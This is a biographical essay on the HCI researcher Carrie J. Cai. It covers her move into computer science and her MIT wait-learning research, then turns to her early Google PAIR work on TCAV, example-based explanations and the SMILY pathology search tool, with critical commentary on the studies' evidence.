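# Carrie J. Cai: a professional biography, from MIT to Google's People + AI Research group

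## From human biology at Stanford to computer science at MIT (to 2013)

Carrie J. Cai researches human-computer interaction at Google DeepMind, where she leads work on human-AI interaction in the People + AI Research group. She is known for developing wait-learning, a way to study during short waits, at MIT, and for years of research into how doctors, musicians, programmers and others can understand and steer AI systems.

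Human-computer interaction, or HCI, is the field that designs computer systems around the people who use them and tests the designs with those people. The tests are usually user studies, in which researchers give recruits a task to do with the system and record results such as how long they take, what they get wrong, what they remember afterwards and whether they enjoyed it. To compare two designs, researchers often have each person try both, with half the group starting on each, so that practice and tiredness favour neither. The samples are small compared with those in medicine or polling, commonly a dozen or twenty people. A study this small can detect a large difference between designs but will miss many modest ones, which is one reason HCI papers rely so heavily on interviews and participants' comments.

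HCI researchers publish their main results at conferences, where a peer-reviewed full paper has roughly the standing of a journal article in other sciences. CHI is the largest of these conferences. UIST concentrates on new interface technology, CSCW on how people work together through computers, and IUI on interfaces that use AI. Each year the organisers give a small share of the accepted papers a best-paper award and others an honourable mention, the tier below. CHI also awards separate prizes in lighter categories, such as student competitions and case studies. An award reflects reviewers' and committee members' opinion of a paper when it came out, before anyone had tried to repeat the work.

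### Stanford and Berkeley

Cai earned a B.A. in Human Biology and an M.A. in Education from Stanford University, both dated 2008. As an undergraduate, she was a research assistant at the Stanford Center for Infant Studies, where she investigated how young children acquire language. She continued to study how people learn and retain vocabulary in her two MIT theses.

Neither degree involved programming. In her 2020 guide, *Tips for non-traditional applicants to CS grad school*, Cai explains that she was the first in her family to attend college, had no mentors in computer science and did not think to take a course in it. She changed her mind during a project designing interfaces for education, when she found that she could not build or test her own ideas without knowing how to program. She learned to code in 2010, at 24, two years after college.

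She did much of the catching up at the University of California, Berkeley, where she soon began teaching as well. According to Cai, she helped develop the university's first introductory computer science course for students majoring in other subjects. She also taught at Berkeley's Computer Science Self-Paced Center, where students work through programming courses at their own speed.

Her first listed computer science publication also came out of Berkeley. With Anuj Tewari, Ingrid Liu and the Berkeley professor John Canny, she co-wrote *An Analysis of the Dialogic Complexities* (2012), a conference paper on designing a conversational agent, a program that talks with its users, for preschool children. Tewari, who was Canny's doctoral student, describes the wider project in *Speech-enabled Systems for Language Learning* (2013) and thanks Cai as a collaborator. The agent, an animated character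 called Spot, played a guessing game with children. Spot named two objects, turned both into question marks and hid one in a box, and the child asked questions to work out which one it was. The researchers argued for starting so young because gaps in children's language appear before school begins and predict how they will do for years afterwards. Tewari's group ran a month-long study of Spot with 20 preschoolers. Much of the engineering went into rules for handling cases where the software misrecognized a child's speech or misinterpreted a question, a problem that Cai's next project also faced.

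### Admission to MIT

In the preface to her doctoral thesis, *Wait-Learning*, Cai (2017) writes that she applied to MIT's PhD programme in computer science only "a few months" after learning to code. At that point she had finished only one regular university course in the subject, Berkeley's CS 61A, with an A+. She had also taken a community-college course in Java and, as an undergraduate, linear algebra and introductory mechanical engineering. She was taking or planning to take three more Berkeley courses, on data structures, machine structures and discrete mathematics. She had done some research on a language-learning interface for children (probably the Berkeley project) and on how people learn computer science.

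MIT admitted her, and in the acknowledgments Cai credits Victor Zue and Stephanie Seneff, who "took a chance on me", with making the change of career possible. Both worked at MIT on software that recognises and responds to speech. In her master's thesis she also thanks Zue for inspiring her to pursue graduate study there. Her future adviser suggested that she first fill the gaps in her knowledge, so she spent part of her first year in undergraduate classes on software engineering, algorithms, web programming and data structures, and did less research than the other new doctoral students.

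### A Tetris game for learning words

Cai's master's thesis, *Adapting Existing Games for Education using Speech Recognition* (2013), drew on both the education degree and the new technical training. Seneff supervised it jointly with Robert Miller, an MIT professor of HCI. Flashcard drills and arcade games both consist of one short trial after another, yet people find the drills tedious and the games hard to put down. Designers of educational games had mostly built new ones or adapted slower kinds, such as card games. Cai wanted to put the drill inside a fast game that adults already knew. Tetris players' eyes and hands are fully occupied with steering falling blocks into complete rows, which left speech for the drill.

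In her version, Tetrilingo, each block comes with a picture. Players must say the right word for the picture to rotate the block. Otherwise, they can only slide it sideways and down, which makes it hard to fit. The same rule would also work for matching capitals with countries or events with dates.

Cai first tried the idea with two graduate students, using paper cut-outs, then had eight MIT students play successive digital versions over six weeks. Players began steering each block as soon as it appeared and neglected the word, so she made the blocks travel along a horizontal chute for a few seconds before they fell. Because this slowed the game, she narrowed the board from ten columns to eight so that players would clear rows at about the usual rate. She also moved the recording control from the R key to the space bar, which players held down while they spoke.

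For the user studies, Cai recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first pilot, eight of ten players almost never got to rotate a block, apparently because their microphones were too poor for the speech recogniser. Cai eventually added an entrance test in which the software had to recognise the player saying "pig" three times in a row. Between a third and a half of those who took it passed.

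The first study compared two ways of learning. In one session, the word appeared beside its picture every time. In the other, it appeared only the first time, and after that the player had to recall it, with a hint after four seconds. Psychologists call the second method retrieval practice, and decades of research had found that it produces longer-lasting memories than rereading. Cai knew of no study that had tried it in a fast arcade game, where the extra effort might overwhelm people. Each player learned seven invented words per session, from a set of 28 that included "wug" and "blicket", then took one quiz after 45 seconds of arithmetic and another three to five days later.

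Thirteen people gave usable results. On the later quiz, they produced significantly more of the words they had practised recalling, an average of 2.38 out of seven compared with 1.23 for the words practised without recall (p = 0.002). If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would arise in about two of every thousand studies. The thesis text gives the higher average for the session without recall, but this must be a mistake, because Cai's own statistical test favours recall. So does *Adapting Arcade Games for Learning* (2013), the short paper on the study that she took to the student research competition at CHI in Paris. When players only had to pick the right word from a list, the two methods did not differ reliably.

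However, players enjoyed the easier session slightly more, rating it 6.31 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.85 for the recall session. The better learners mostly liked both equally, while half of the weaker ones preferred having the word in view. Three of the weaker learners believed they had learned more in the easier session, although at least one of their quizzes showed the opposite.

Cai then tested a compromise where players chose between two words on the screen. Free recall again led to better scores on the later quiz that asked players to produce the words (p = 0.005). But when she asked which version they would pick to have fun while learning, eight of thirteen players ranked the two-word version first, and six of those eight ranked free recall last. One player suggested that the game start by showing the word, then offer the two-word choice, and finally show only the picture.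 Cai included a similar idea in her proposals for future work.

A sample of thirteen people is small, the second study drew on people who had already done the first, and the words were nonsense that nobody had a reason to learn. The memory result is still believable because it agrees with a large body of earlier research and came out the same way twice. The findings on enjoyment are suggestive at best.

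### How the game helped the speech recogniser

The other half of the thesis concerns speech recognition errors. Cai, Miller and Seneff published it separately as *Enhancing Speech Recognition in Fast-Paced Educational Games using Contextual Cues* (2013). They analysed 2,351 recordings from the players. When the recogniser had to choose among all 28 invented words, it got only 55% right with one pronunciation per word to match against, and 63% with twenty. Accuracy varied widely between players, partly because of their equipment, and reached 94% for the best player.

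In 85% of the errors, the recogniser rejected a correct word, and in 2% it accepted a wrong one. Rejections also led to more rejections, because players kept repeating the same word as a block fell, and each repeat was likely to fail for the same reason. One player complained that the game seemed to be "counting off for something I knew."

Cai's remedy was to use what the game already had on record. A general speech recogniser has to allow for almost anything, whereas Tetrilingo's software had a list of the words each player had met and the answer to the current picture. She replayed the recordings through altered recognisers to see how much this was worth:

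- *A smaller vocabulary.* The recogniser considered only words that had already appeared in that session, seven at most. Accuracy rose by 27% over the fixed list of 28.
- *A more lenient match.* A speech recogniser produces a ranked list of guesses. Counting the player as correct if the right word was anywhere in the top four, instead of only in first place, raised accuracy from 59% to 73%. Wrongly accepted answers increased only a little.
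- *The player's own voice.* When a word first appears, the player can see it and hear it, so the first attempt is probably correct. Training the pronunciations on those first attempts added 3%. Training on other people's first attempts gave no significant gain.

Leniency is risky in a teaching game, since a learner whose mistake is accepted may remember it. Cai judged the risk worth taking because players tended to speak only when they had some idea of the answer, and because most wrongly accepted recordings were oddities such as silence, cut-off words or deliberate nonsense. That seems right for a game of this kind. She used the replayed recordings to measure accuracy, but did not test whether people learned more or enjoyed the game more with the improved recogniser.

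In January 2013, while Cai was still working on her thesis, the data-analysis company Palantir invited her to its Palo Alto headquarters as one of nine finalists for its Scholarship for Women in Technology, and she won first place.

### Her views on starting late

In the preface to her doctoral thesis, Cai hopes her own history has proved "that it is never too late to learn Computer Science", and calls it unproductive to sort people into "technical and non-technical buckets". She wants people in the humanities and sciences to learn programming to solve the hardest problems in their own fields. Khan Academy, the free online-education site, profiled her in a 2014 series meant to show students the variety of people who work in computing. A 26-year-old who was just learning to code wrote in to say the story was encouraging.

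Cai attributes her successful change of field to "lots of luck" and a community of support, and one career cannot show how often such a change succeeds. Her career is still some evidence against the idea that people divide early into those who can do technical work and those who cannot. The 2020 guide gives practical advice to people applying to doctoral programmes in computer science from outside science and engineering.

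Its main advice is to treat the applicant's other field as the selling point. Most applicants will write about computing, and Cai sees little sense in trying to "out-CS" them. She recommends opening the personal statement with a problem from the applicant's own field, then explaining how it led to programming and what a computer science degree would make possible. Her own statement began with her French teacher using digital technology in class for the first time. Because admissions committees will still doubt whether such an applicant can program, she recommends listing technical courses separately, including those in progress, so that they aren't overlooked in a transcript full of humanities courses.

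Letters of recommendation should, if possible, come from professors who are well known in their field. Someone new to computer science will probably have recommenders from another discipline, so the letters need to explain the recommenders' credentials to readers who may not know their names. Some applicants can also find research to do in a computer science department before they apply. Cai, who had a master's degree in education, contacted two professors who studied how people learn computer science, and emphasized her experience with education projects over her limited programming.

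Finally, Cai advises admitted students to spend their first year on undergraduate fundamentals, and to find out before enrolling whether their prospective adviser will agree to this. In her experience, few advisers propose it, because they want new students to start producing research. By the third year, students who spend a lot of time on courses may meet with disapproval, and some of Cai's classmates told her they wished they had learned the basics first.

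## Wait-learning: the doctoral research at MIT (2013–2017)

Tetrilingo put vocabulary practice into a game that people might play anyway. For her doctorate, which Robert Miller supervised, Cai looked for practice time that people already had. Many adults want to learn a language or build some other skill but keep putting off practice to do more urgent things. They also spend short periods waiting for an elevator, an internet connection or a friend's reply, and tend to check email or social media while they wait.

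In her doctoral thesis, Cai attributes wasted waiting time to effort and bad timing. To study during a ten-second wait, a person must remember to study, decide to do it and open the right app, by which time the wait may be over. An app's daily reminder removes the need to remember, but it often arrives while the person is busy with something else. Cai proposed an approach she named wait-learning, in which software detects that a person is waiting and offers a short exercise at that moment, near where the person is already looking.

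The exercise had to be a microtask, a piece of work small enough to finish in seconds. Vocabulary suits this because people can learn each word separately, whereas the parts of algebra depend on each other. People forget new material fast at first and then more slowly, and they remember vocabulary longer if they review it on several different days than if they do the same number of reviews in one sitting. Spaced repetition applies this finding by scheduling each review for roughly when the learner is about to forget, so the gaps grow as a word becomes familiar.

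### WaitChatter

Cai started with instant messaging, where anyone who sends a message has to wait for a reply that may never come. With Miller, Philip Guo and James Glass, she built WaitChatter, a Google Chat extension that teaches French or Spanish nouns in a small panel, visible only to the user, below the box where they type.

Cai had WaitChatter detect two kinds of wait. One begins after the user sends a message and before the friend starts to answer. People often send a single thought as several short messages, so an exercise that appeared at once could interrupt the next one. WaitChatter therefore paused for 1.5 seconds and showed an exercise only if the user had not resumed typing. With a longer pause, more users would have left the chat window before the exercise appeared. Earlier research had found that the window was still in focus only about 60% of the time after one second, and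 about half the time after five. The 1.5 seconds seems a fair compromise. In complete logs from seven users, 70% of the follow-up messages begun within 30 seconds were begun during that pause.

The other kind of wait begins when the notice that the friend "is typing" appears and the user is not typing.

An exercise stayed on the screen for 10 seconds and then faded if the user ignored it. The first time a word appeared, the user could click to see the translation and say whether the word was new to them. New words went into the user's vocabulary list and came back as quizzes. After one exercise, the user could press an arrow key for another, so they could do several during a long wait.

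Each learner worked on a set of five flashcards. A card's score rose by one with each right answer and fell by one with each wrong answer, and a card with a score of three, for example, appeared only in every third round of practice. When the score was below three, the learner translated the word into English. At three, the learner translated it from English, which is harder. At four, WaitChatter counted the word as learned and retired it to make room for a new one. The rule did not factor in the time between right answers, so a user who kept pressing the arrow key could "learn" a word in a single sitting, without the benefit of spacing. Some users asked for retired words to come back after a few days.

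WaitChatter took new words from a list of 446 common nouns or from the conversation itself. When it picked a noun from a message, it sent Google Translate both the noun alone and the full message, and used the translation only if the same foreign word appeared in both results.

### Two weeks of chatting

Twenty people used WaitChatter on their own computers for two weeks, as much as they liked. In the final quiz, they correctly translated an average of 57 new words from English into French or Spanish, which was about four for each day of the study and 66% of the new words they had seen. When translating from the foreign language into English, they got 92% right. The least frequent chatter learned 17 words, and the person who saw the most new words learned 161.

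These totals need some discounting. About 40% to 60% of the words were cognates, which resemble their English equivalents and are easier to remember. Seventeen of the participants were students, half had taken classes in the language, and all chatted on Google regularly. Cai had no comparison group at this stage, so the study shows that people can learn words this way, but not that they learn more than they would with an ordinary flashcard app.

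The waits were usually long enough to finish an exercise. When an exercise appeared 1.5 seconds after a user sent a message, the user took 3.6 seconds on average to move to the answer box. The median exercise took 1.83 seconds to complete. If that time starts at the answer box, as it seems to, the user would finish about seven seconds after sending the message. The median wait for the friend's next message was 11 seconds, about four seconds longer than needed. But the most common wait was only 4 seconds, so the reply would often arrive before the user had begun to answer.

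To test whether timing mattered, Cai had WaitChatter show exercises during detected waits on one day and at random moments of active chatting on the next, at about the same overall rate. Users responded to 49.1% of the exercises shown after they sent a message, 44.5% of the random ones shown while they had the chat box in focus, and 41.2% of those shown while the friend was typing. Because making three comparisons raises the risk of a false positive, Cai required a p-value under 0.0167 for each instead of the usual 0.05. Only the difference between the sent-message and friend-typing rates met that threshold (p = 0.0085). The difference between the sent-message and random rates did not (p = 0.0498), although users started exercises about 0.4 seconds sooner after sending a message than at random moments, a difference that was statistically significant in a separate test.

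Detecting a wait therefore helped less than the name wait-learning might suggest, and detecting one of the two kinds of wait did not help at all. Cai suggests that people who see the typing notice are already thinking about the coming reply, or have looked away. Location mattered more. The response rate fell to 31.2% when a random exercise appeared while the user was active on the page but outside the chat box.

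The participants did not notice any pattern in the timing. Every evening they rated how well the exercises had fitted into their day and how much they had enjoyed using WaitChatter, and neither rating differed reliably between the timed and the random days. One rating a day is a coarse measure, as Cai acknowledges, but the interviews suggest another reason for the lack of difference. Users found even badly timed exercises easy to ignore, because the panel never covered anything and the exercise disappeared by itself. They valued WaitChatter because, as one put it, "I didn't feel like I was taking extra time out of my day".

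### WaitSuite's five kinds of waiting

Cai then released WaitChatter to the public, and by late 2015 it had over 900 installations. She also heard from many people who liked the idea but did not use instant messaging. To reach them, and to learn which waits are worth using, she built WaitSuite with Miller and Anji Ren, an undergraduate she was mentoring. Its five apps share one set of flashcards, so a learner can see a word while waiting for an elevator and practise it later on a laptop.

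*WaitSuite*, by Cai, Ren and Miller, describes a two-week trial with 25 university students and staff. Nobody used all five apps, because the elevator app ran only on iPhones and the inbox app only on Android phones. The table gives the median wait, the median time users took to start an exercise, and the average share of automatic exercises they responded to.

| Setting | Wait | Time to start | Response rate |
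|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for an elevator | 52.9 s | 10.0 s | 46.7% |
| Pulling down a phone's inbox to refresh it | 2.3 s | 1.6 s | 62.5% |
| Connecting a laptop to wifi | 6.8 s | 7.3 s | 17.5% |
| Sending an email | 0.7 s | 2.7 s | 39.8% |
| Waiting for a chat reply | 10.2 s | 2.9 s | 13.4% |

The length of the wait does not explain these rates. Cai and colleagues also point to how easily the user can get to the exercise and how much else is competing for the user's attention. If starting takes much less time than the wait, the exercise is worth the trouble. If starting takes at least as long as the wait, people respond only when they have little else on their minds.

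Elevator users had to take out and unlock a phone, but they had most of a minute and nothing to think about. The true wait was somewhat shorter, because the measurement could include the ride. People refreshing an inbox were already using their phones and were often just bored, and in 89% of cases no new mail arrived. Wifi usually connected before users could reach the exercise, and they were busy opening a browser. Three people with unreliable connections, who were used to watching the wifi icon, did use the wifi app often. Across all of that app's users, the average rating of how irritating it was to connect fell from 3.68 to 2.19 on a seven-point scale.

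Email and chat fit this pattern less well. Sending an email involves practically no wait, yet people responded to two in five exercises, apparently when the email completed a piece of work. One man who had just written to friends about a party ignored the exercise because he still had to book the restaurant. Waiting for a chat reply leaves plenty of time for an exercise, and the exercises were easy to reach, but chat had the lowest response rate. According to the interviews, many participants chatted while doing other work, which made the flashcards a third task. Chat users also got over 20 exercises a day, so they knew they could skip one and soon get another. Despite the low response rate, chat produced the most completed exercises of any app, 6.6 a day.

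This account is a useful checklist for designers, but the evidence for it is loose. Cai and colleagues derived it from the same five cases it explains, judged the competing demands largely from what users told them afterwards, and had different people use different apps. They say they reached it by inductive analysis rather than a controlled study. A proper test would use it to predict response rates in a sixth kind of wait.

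The participants learned an average of 35 new words, fewer than in the WaitChatter study, probably because some of them rarely used Google Chat. Seventeen of the 25 spread their practice over several apps, while the other eight did more than three-quarters of theirs in a single app.

### Eight weeks against email reminders

In a trial that she reports only in her thesis, Cai compared WaitChatter with a website that had the same flashcards, a comparison missing from the first study. For eight weeks, 21 regular users of Google Chat learned French or Spanish, switching between the two methods each week. During the website weeks, they received an email with a link to the site on any day they had not practised. Each method had its own list of words, matched for how common the words were, and a quiz at the end covered both lists.

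Participants could translate an average of 28 words from their WaitChatter weeks into the foreign language, compared with 15 from their reminder weeks (p < 0.01). They completed more flashcards with WaitChatter (415, against 217 on the website) and practised on more days (35%, against 16%). They went through about 40 cards in a row when they visited the website and 14 in the chat panel. The number of words learned per flashcard did not differ reliably, so WaitChatter's advantage came from getting people to practise more.

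Nineteen of the 21 preferred WaitChatter. Many explained that the emails arrived among more important messages, and some began deleting them on sight. One of the two who disagreed was a complete beginner who became frustrated at getting words wrong during a conversation. The other used Google Chat mainly for work and usually dealt with all his email in the evening, so the reminders suited him.

Cai had worried that flashcards might spoil the conversations, but found some evidence of the opposite. Participants took an average of 5.4 minutes to start answering a message in WaitChatter weeks and 9.8 minutes in reminder weeks. Individual times varied enormously, but the difference was statistically significant. Without flashcards, people went to other websites while they waited. The page containing the chat was in view for 55% of incoming messages in WaitChatter weeks and 43% in reminder weeks.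 Participants rated chatting as slightly more mentally demanding with WaitChatter (2.2 versus 1.7 out of 7). This difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), so the flashcards may still have added a small burden.

This trial is the best evidence for wait-learning, because each person tried both methods and the main measure was a quiz instead of an opinion. It does favour WaitChatter in one respect, because everyone in it chatted regularly and so had plenty of the waits the software needs. The amount learned was also modest, at 28 words in four weeks of use. That is about one a day, a quarter of the rate in the first study. The rate might have dropped because participants no longer got words from their own conversations, or because they had longer to forget what they learned early on.

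One objection to wait-learning is that people need idle moments for rest or reflection. Cai and colleagues accept that it is a poor fit for anyone who already uses waits well. But most of their participants had been filling that time with social media, phone games or repeatedly checking email, and several said the flashcards felt like a game too. The researchers suggest the same method could prompt people to stretch, meditate or relax.

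### Putting small tasks in order

Most of the work that people put off takes longer than a flashcard and needs more context. Cai studied this kind of work with Shamsi Iqbal and Jaime Teevan as an intern at Microsoft Research in the summer of 2015. In *Chain Reactions*, they examined whether the order of microtasks matters when a demanding job such as writing is split into them. They began by interviewing ten people who write for a living or as a regular part of their jobs. Many said that getting started was the hardest part, and that they eased themselves in by correcting text they had already written.

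The researchers then gave workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk short series of editing tasks, using sentences from the abstracts of HCI papers. Easy tasks included finding a word that appeared twice in a row. Hard ones included paraphrasing the sentence for a five-year-old. In three experiments with between 173 and 201 people each, they varied the earlier tasks and measured how people did on the last one:

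- *Easy tasks went faster after more of the same.* Workers found the repeated word in 14.9 seconds if they had just done the same check on other sentences, and in 18.5 seconds if they had just made different corrections to the same sentence.
- *Hard tasks felt easier when the sentence stayed the same.* Workers rated the paraphrase as less demanding if they had already rewritten that sentence in other ways.
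- *Moderately easy tasks helped people begin.* Workers started typing the paraphrase after 16 seconds if they had first judged the wording of the same sentence, compared with 47 seconds if they came to it cold.

The last result is less impressive than it looks because the people who started sooner had already read the sentence. They did not finish the paraphrase any faster or write a better one. Still, an earlier start may help people who have trouble starting. The paper received an honourable mention at CHI 2016. Years later, Cai's research on prompt chaining also used chains of small steps, with a language model doing the steps.

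The thesis's final system, Deadspace Finder, uses empty space on web pages instead of waiting time. Pop-ups cover what a person is reading, so Cai wrote software that finds an empty area on the page, puts a flashcard or other minor item there, and removes it if the page changes and needs the space. She tested how well it found empty space on 500 web pages, then had 20 people use it for ten days. They noticed the items 73% of the time and found them less disruptive than pop-ups. The approach suits material that readers can miss without harm.

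Cai had also planned a version for groups, such as students waiting for a lecture to begin. In her 2015 outline of the project, she imagined early arrivals gradually ruling out wrong answers to a question, leaving fewer choices for later arrivals. The finished thesis does not include the group version.

### Mentors, recognition and press

In November 2015, Cai presented her plans at UIST's doctoral symposium and attended Rising Stars, a workshop for women hoping to go into research. Her workshop profile, *Carrie Cai*, describes her broad interest as systems that help people learn and get more done when they have little time. She spent the following summer as a visiting student with Stanford's HCI group. In the thesis, she thanks six mentors from her summer internships: Teevan, Iqbal, George Zhang, Ed Chi, Dan Russell and Michael Bernstein.

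She defended the thesis in April 2017. That month the university publicised WaitSuite in the MIT News article *Learn a language while you wait for WiFi*, and BBC News interviewed her about it. The MIT article quotes Teevan, who calls the work "really interesting", and describes her as "not involved in the paper". That is accurate, but Teevan had been Cai's internship mentor and her co-author on the microtask study. Teevan also praises the software for teaching words from the user's own conversations, a feature that Cai and her colleagues had switched off for the WaitSuite trial.

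According to MIT News, Cai also said the apps could teach mathematics, medical terms or legal jargon. The apps would probably work for medical and legal terms, since people can learn these one at a time, like foreign words. Mathematics is more doubtful, because her own papers give algebra as an example of a subject whose parts depend too much on each other to learn in isolation.

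## Joining Google: explanations, medical tools and music (2017–2021)

Cai joined Google as an HCI research scientist in October 2017, six months after defending her thesis on wait-learning. The software she had built at MIT mostly followed rules she wrote, such as when to show a flashcard. At Google she turned to machine-learning models, which learn patterns from examples. Even the engineers who train such a model often cannot tell why it gives a particular answer.

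### The People + AI Research group

Three months before Cai arrived, Google had launched People + AI Research (PAIR), a group that studies and designs how people work with AI systems. Its leaders were Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas of Google Brain, the company's deep-learning research team. Viégas, Jess Holbrook and Wattenberg (2018) also count Holbrook as a co-founder in their review of the group's work, *How we worked to make AI for everyone in 2018*. PAIR started with 12 full-time staff, according to Engadget's *Google’s ‘PAIR’ project wants AI and humans to get along* (2017). Stanford HAI's *Fernanda Viégas*, an older profile from the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes PAIR as part of Google Brain, and Cai's early Google papers list the Brain team as her affiliation.

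When Wattenberg and Viégas (2017) announced the group in *PAIR* on 10 July 2017, they divided its research by the people it was meant to help: engineers who build AI, experts such as doctors and musicians who use it in their work, and the general public. Over the next four years, Cai ran studies with all three.

Her most frequent co-author in this period was Michael Terry, who worked with her on the pathology and music studies. Been Kim was first author of the interpretability paper described next and also worked with Cai on the pathology search tools. Wattenberg and Viégas co-authored both.

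### TCAV: testing a model for concepts

Interpretability research studies why a machine-learning model gives the outputs it does. A common tool for image classifiers was the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most to the model's answer for one picture. To learn how the model recognises zebras in general, a person has to look through many maps. The person also cannot choose which features the maps show, so a bright patch on a zebra's flank may reflect its stripes, its colour or its outline.

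Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed a method that lets people ask about a concept of their choice. They called it Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. A neural network processes an image in layers, and each layer turns it into a list of numbers called activations. These can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers. To find out whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras, a researcher takes four steps:

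1. Collect pictures of striped things and a batch of random pictures, run them all through the network, and record their activations at one layer.
2. Train a linear classifier, which finds a flat boundary between the striped points and the random ones. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing to the striped side.
3. For each of many zebra photos, calculate whether a tiny step in the CAV's direction would raise or lower the network's score for "zebra".
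4. Count the share of zebra photos for which the score would rise. This share is the TCAV score.

The third step uses a directional derivative. If f(x) stands for the activations of photo x, h for the function that turns activations into the zebra score, and v for the CAV, scaled to length one, then:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

TCAV score = (number of zebra photos with S(x) > 0) ÷ (number of zebra photos)

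The gradient, ∇h, lists how fast the zebra score changes as each activation grows. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. For example, if a layer has only two activations and a CAV of (0.6, 0.8), a photo with a gradient of (2, −1) gives S = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a little more stripiness would raise the zebra score. A second photo with a gradient of (1, −2) gives S = 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0, so more stripiness would lower the score. If S is positive for 80 of 100 photos, the TCAV score is 0.8.

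Because the score counts only plus and minus signs, a concept that helps very slightly in every photo gets a 1, while one with a large effect in half of them may get 0.5. Kim and colleagues mention that a different measure could account for the size of the effect.

Even a set of pictures with nothing in common will produce a CAV. To exclude meaningless CAVs, the researchers typically repeated the training 500 times and kept a concept only if its scores differed reliably from 0.5. This removed a spurious finding that dots mattered for zebras.

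They then tried TCAV on two widely used image classifiers. Some results were reassuring, such as the importance of red for fire engines and stripes for zebras. Others revealed bias, such as the high relevance of the concept "female" to the label "apron". They also tested a model that grades diabetic eye disease. TCAV linked the model's "mild" grade to a type of aneurysm that is more typical of the next grade up, and the model did often mistake mild cases for moderate ones. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight, but TCAV only measures and gave her no way to do so.

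To check TCAV against a known answer, the researchers trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see which ones had come to rely on the words. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. The researchers also showed saliency maps to 50 people on Mechanical Turk and asked how much the picture and the caption had each mattered to the network. People answered correctly only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as likely to feel very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. They never saw TCAV scores, so the experiment does not show that TCAV would have helped them more.

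Cai is the fourth of seven authors on the paper, which appeared in 2018 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper does not list each author's contribution. It dates from November 2017, a month after she started at Google, so the central idea probably predates her arrival.

### Explaining mistakes with examples

Cai was the first author of *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (2019), which studied a simpler kind of explanation. The study used Quick, Draw!, an online game in which people sketch an object and a neural network guesses what it is. Cai, Jonas Jongejan and Holbrook explained the network's guesses to 1,150 players by showing them drawings from its training data. Normative explanations showed how other people had drawn the intended object, while comparative explanations showed similar-looking drawings of other things.

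When the network failed to recognise a sketch, players who saw normative examples felt they understood the system better and thought it more capable. Comparative examples did not always improve players' opinion of the system, possibly because these examples sometimes exposed its limitations. The study won the best short paper award at IUI 2019.

Improving players' opinion of the network is a questionable goal, though, especially just after it has made a mistake. Players who saw its limitations may have understood it more accurately. The reported results measure how well people felt they understood the system, which can differ from how well they could predict its behavior.

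### Search tools for pathologists

Pathologists examine tissue under a microscope, often to diagnose cancer. For prostate cancer they assign a Gleason grade, an estimate of severity that helps decide between treatments such as surgery, chemotherapy and watchful waiting. Neighbouring grades can look alike, and a pathologist who is unsure may search textbooks or websites for similar cases. Google's SMILY (Similar Medical Images Like Yours) automates this search. Given an image, it finds similar ones from past patients, along with their diagnoses. Hegde and Cai (2019) introduce the project in *Building SMILY, a Human-Centric, Similar-Image Search Tool for Pathology*, and write that doctors will not trust a tool without accurate algorithms, but that accuracy is not always enough.

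One difficulty is that "similar" has no fixed meaning. A pathologist may care about gland shape in one case and inflammation in the next, or about each in turn within a single case. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes several months of work with three pathologists to design ways of expressing these different kinds of similarity, starting from paper cut-outs.

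SMILY turns every image into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers that works like the coordinates in TCAV, and returns the images whose points lie closest to the query. The team built three tools that change the query and leave the neural network as it is:

- *Refine by region.* The pathologist crops the image to the part that matters, such as one gland, and SMILY searches for that part.
- *Refine by example.* The pathologist picks out good results, and SMILY averages their embeddings and searches again from there.
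- *Refine by concept.* The pathologist moves a slider to ask for more or less of a feature, such as fused glands.

The sliders use CAVs. Two pathologists marked which concepts appeared in 100 images, and a linear classifier then found a direction for each concept. TCAV calculates how a small step in that direction would change a model's answer, while SMILY uses the direction to move the search query. Setting a slider to +0.5 adds half of the CAV to the query's embedding, and SMILY returns the images nearest to the new point. About 20 labelled images were enough to get a direction close to the one from the full set, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 would mean the same direction), so adding a concept takes little of an expert's time.

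To check that the tools worked as intended, pathologists rated on a seven-point scale how strongly the desired feature appeared in the results, without knowing which results came from a refined search.

| Tool | Original search | Refined search | Share of cases with more of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 2.8 | 5.3 | 88% |
| Example | 2.8 | 4.6 | 82% |
| Concept | 2.6 | 5.4 | 99% |

The sliders had the strongest effect, but the one for fused glands exposed a weakness of CAVs. When another pathologist tried to guess each concept from the images alone, most guesses were right, but for fused glands the pathologist also named three other concepts, two of them biologically related. With that slider at its maximum, SMILY sometimes returned harmless connective tissue, whose small dots resemble heavily fused glands. A linear classifier can use anything that separates the two sets of pictures,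 including features that accompany the concept or look like it.

Cai and colleagues suggest including such look-alikes among the classifier's training counterexamples, though they did not test this. They did make a similar repair at the other end of the slider, where users who asked for fewer fused glands expected separate glands but sometimes got tissue with no glands at all. The team retrained the CAVs with the opposite concept as the counterexample, but both repairs require someone to notice what the classifier has confused.

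Twelve pathologists, averaging almost ten years' experience after residency, then tried the whole system. Each assessed six prostate images on which pathologists had previously disagreed, three with SMILY and three with a conventional search that only listed the most similar images. They rated the images from SMILY as more useful for diagnosis (4.7 out of 7, against 3.7, p = 0.025) and reported slightly less effort when using it (2.8 against 3.3, p = 0.034). They also trusted SMILY more, and eleven of the twelve preferred it "totally" or "much more".

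Accuracy did not differ reliably between the two (p = 0.55). In the abstract, the researchers describe this as "without a loss in diagnostic accuracy", but 72 diagnoses are too few to establish that. They acknowledge later that detecting subtle differences would take a full clinical trial. The pathologists trusted SMILY more, but there was no evidence that they diagnosed better with it, so it is unclear whether the extra trust was deserved.

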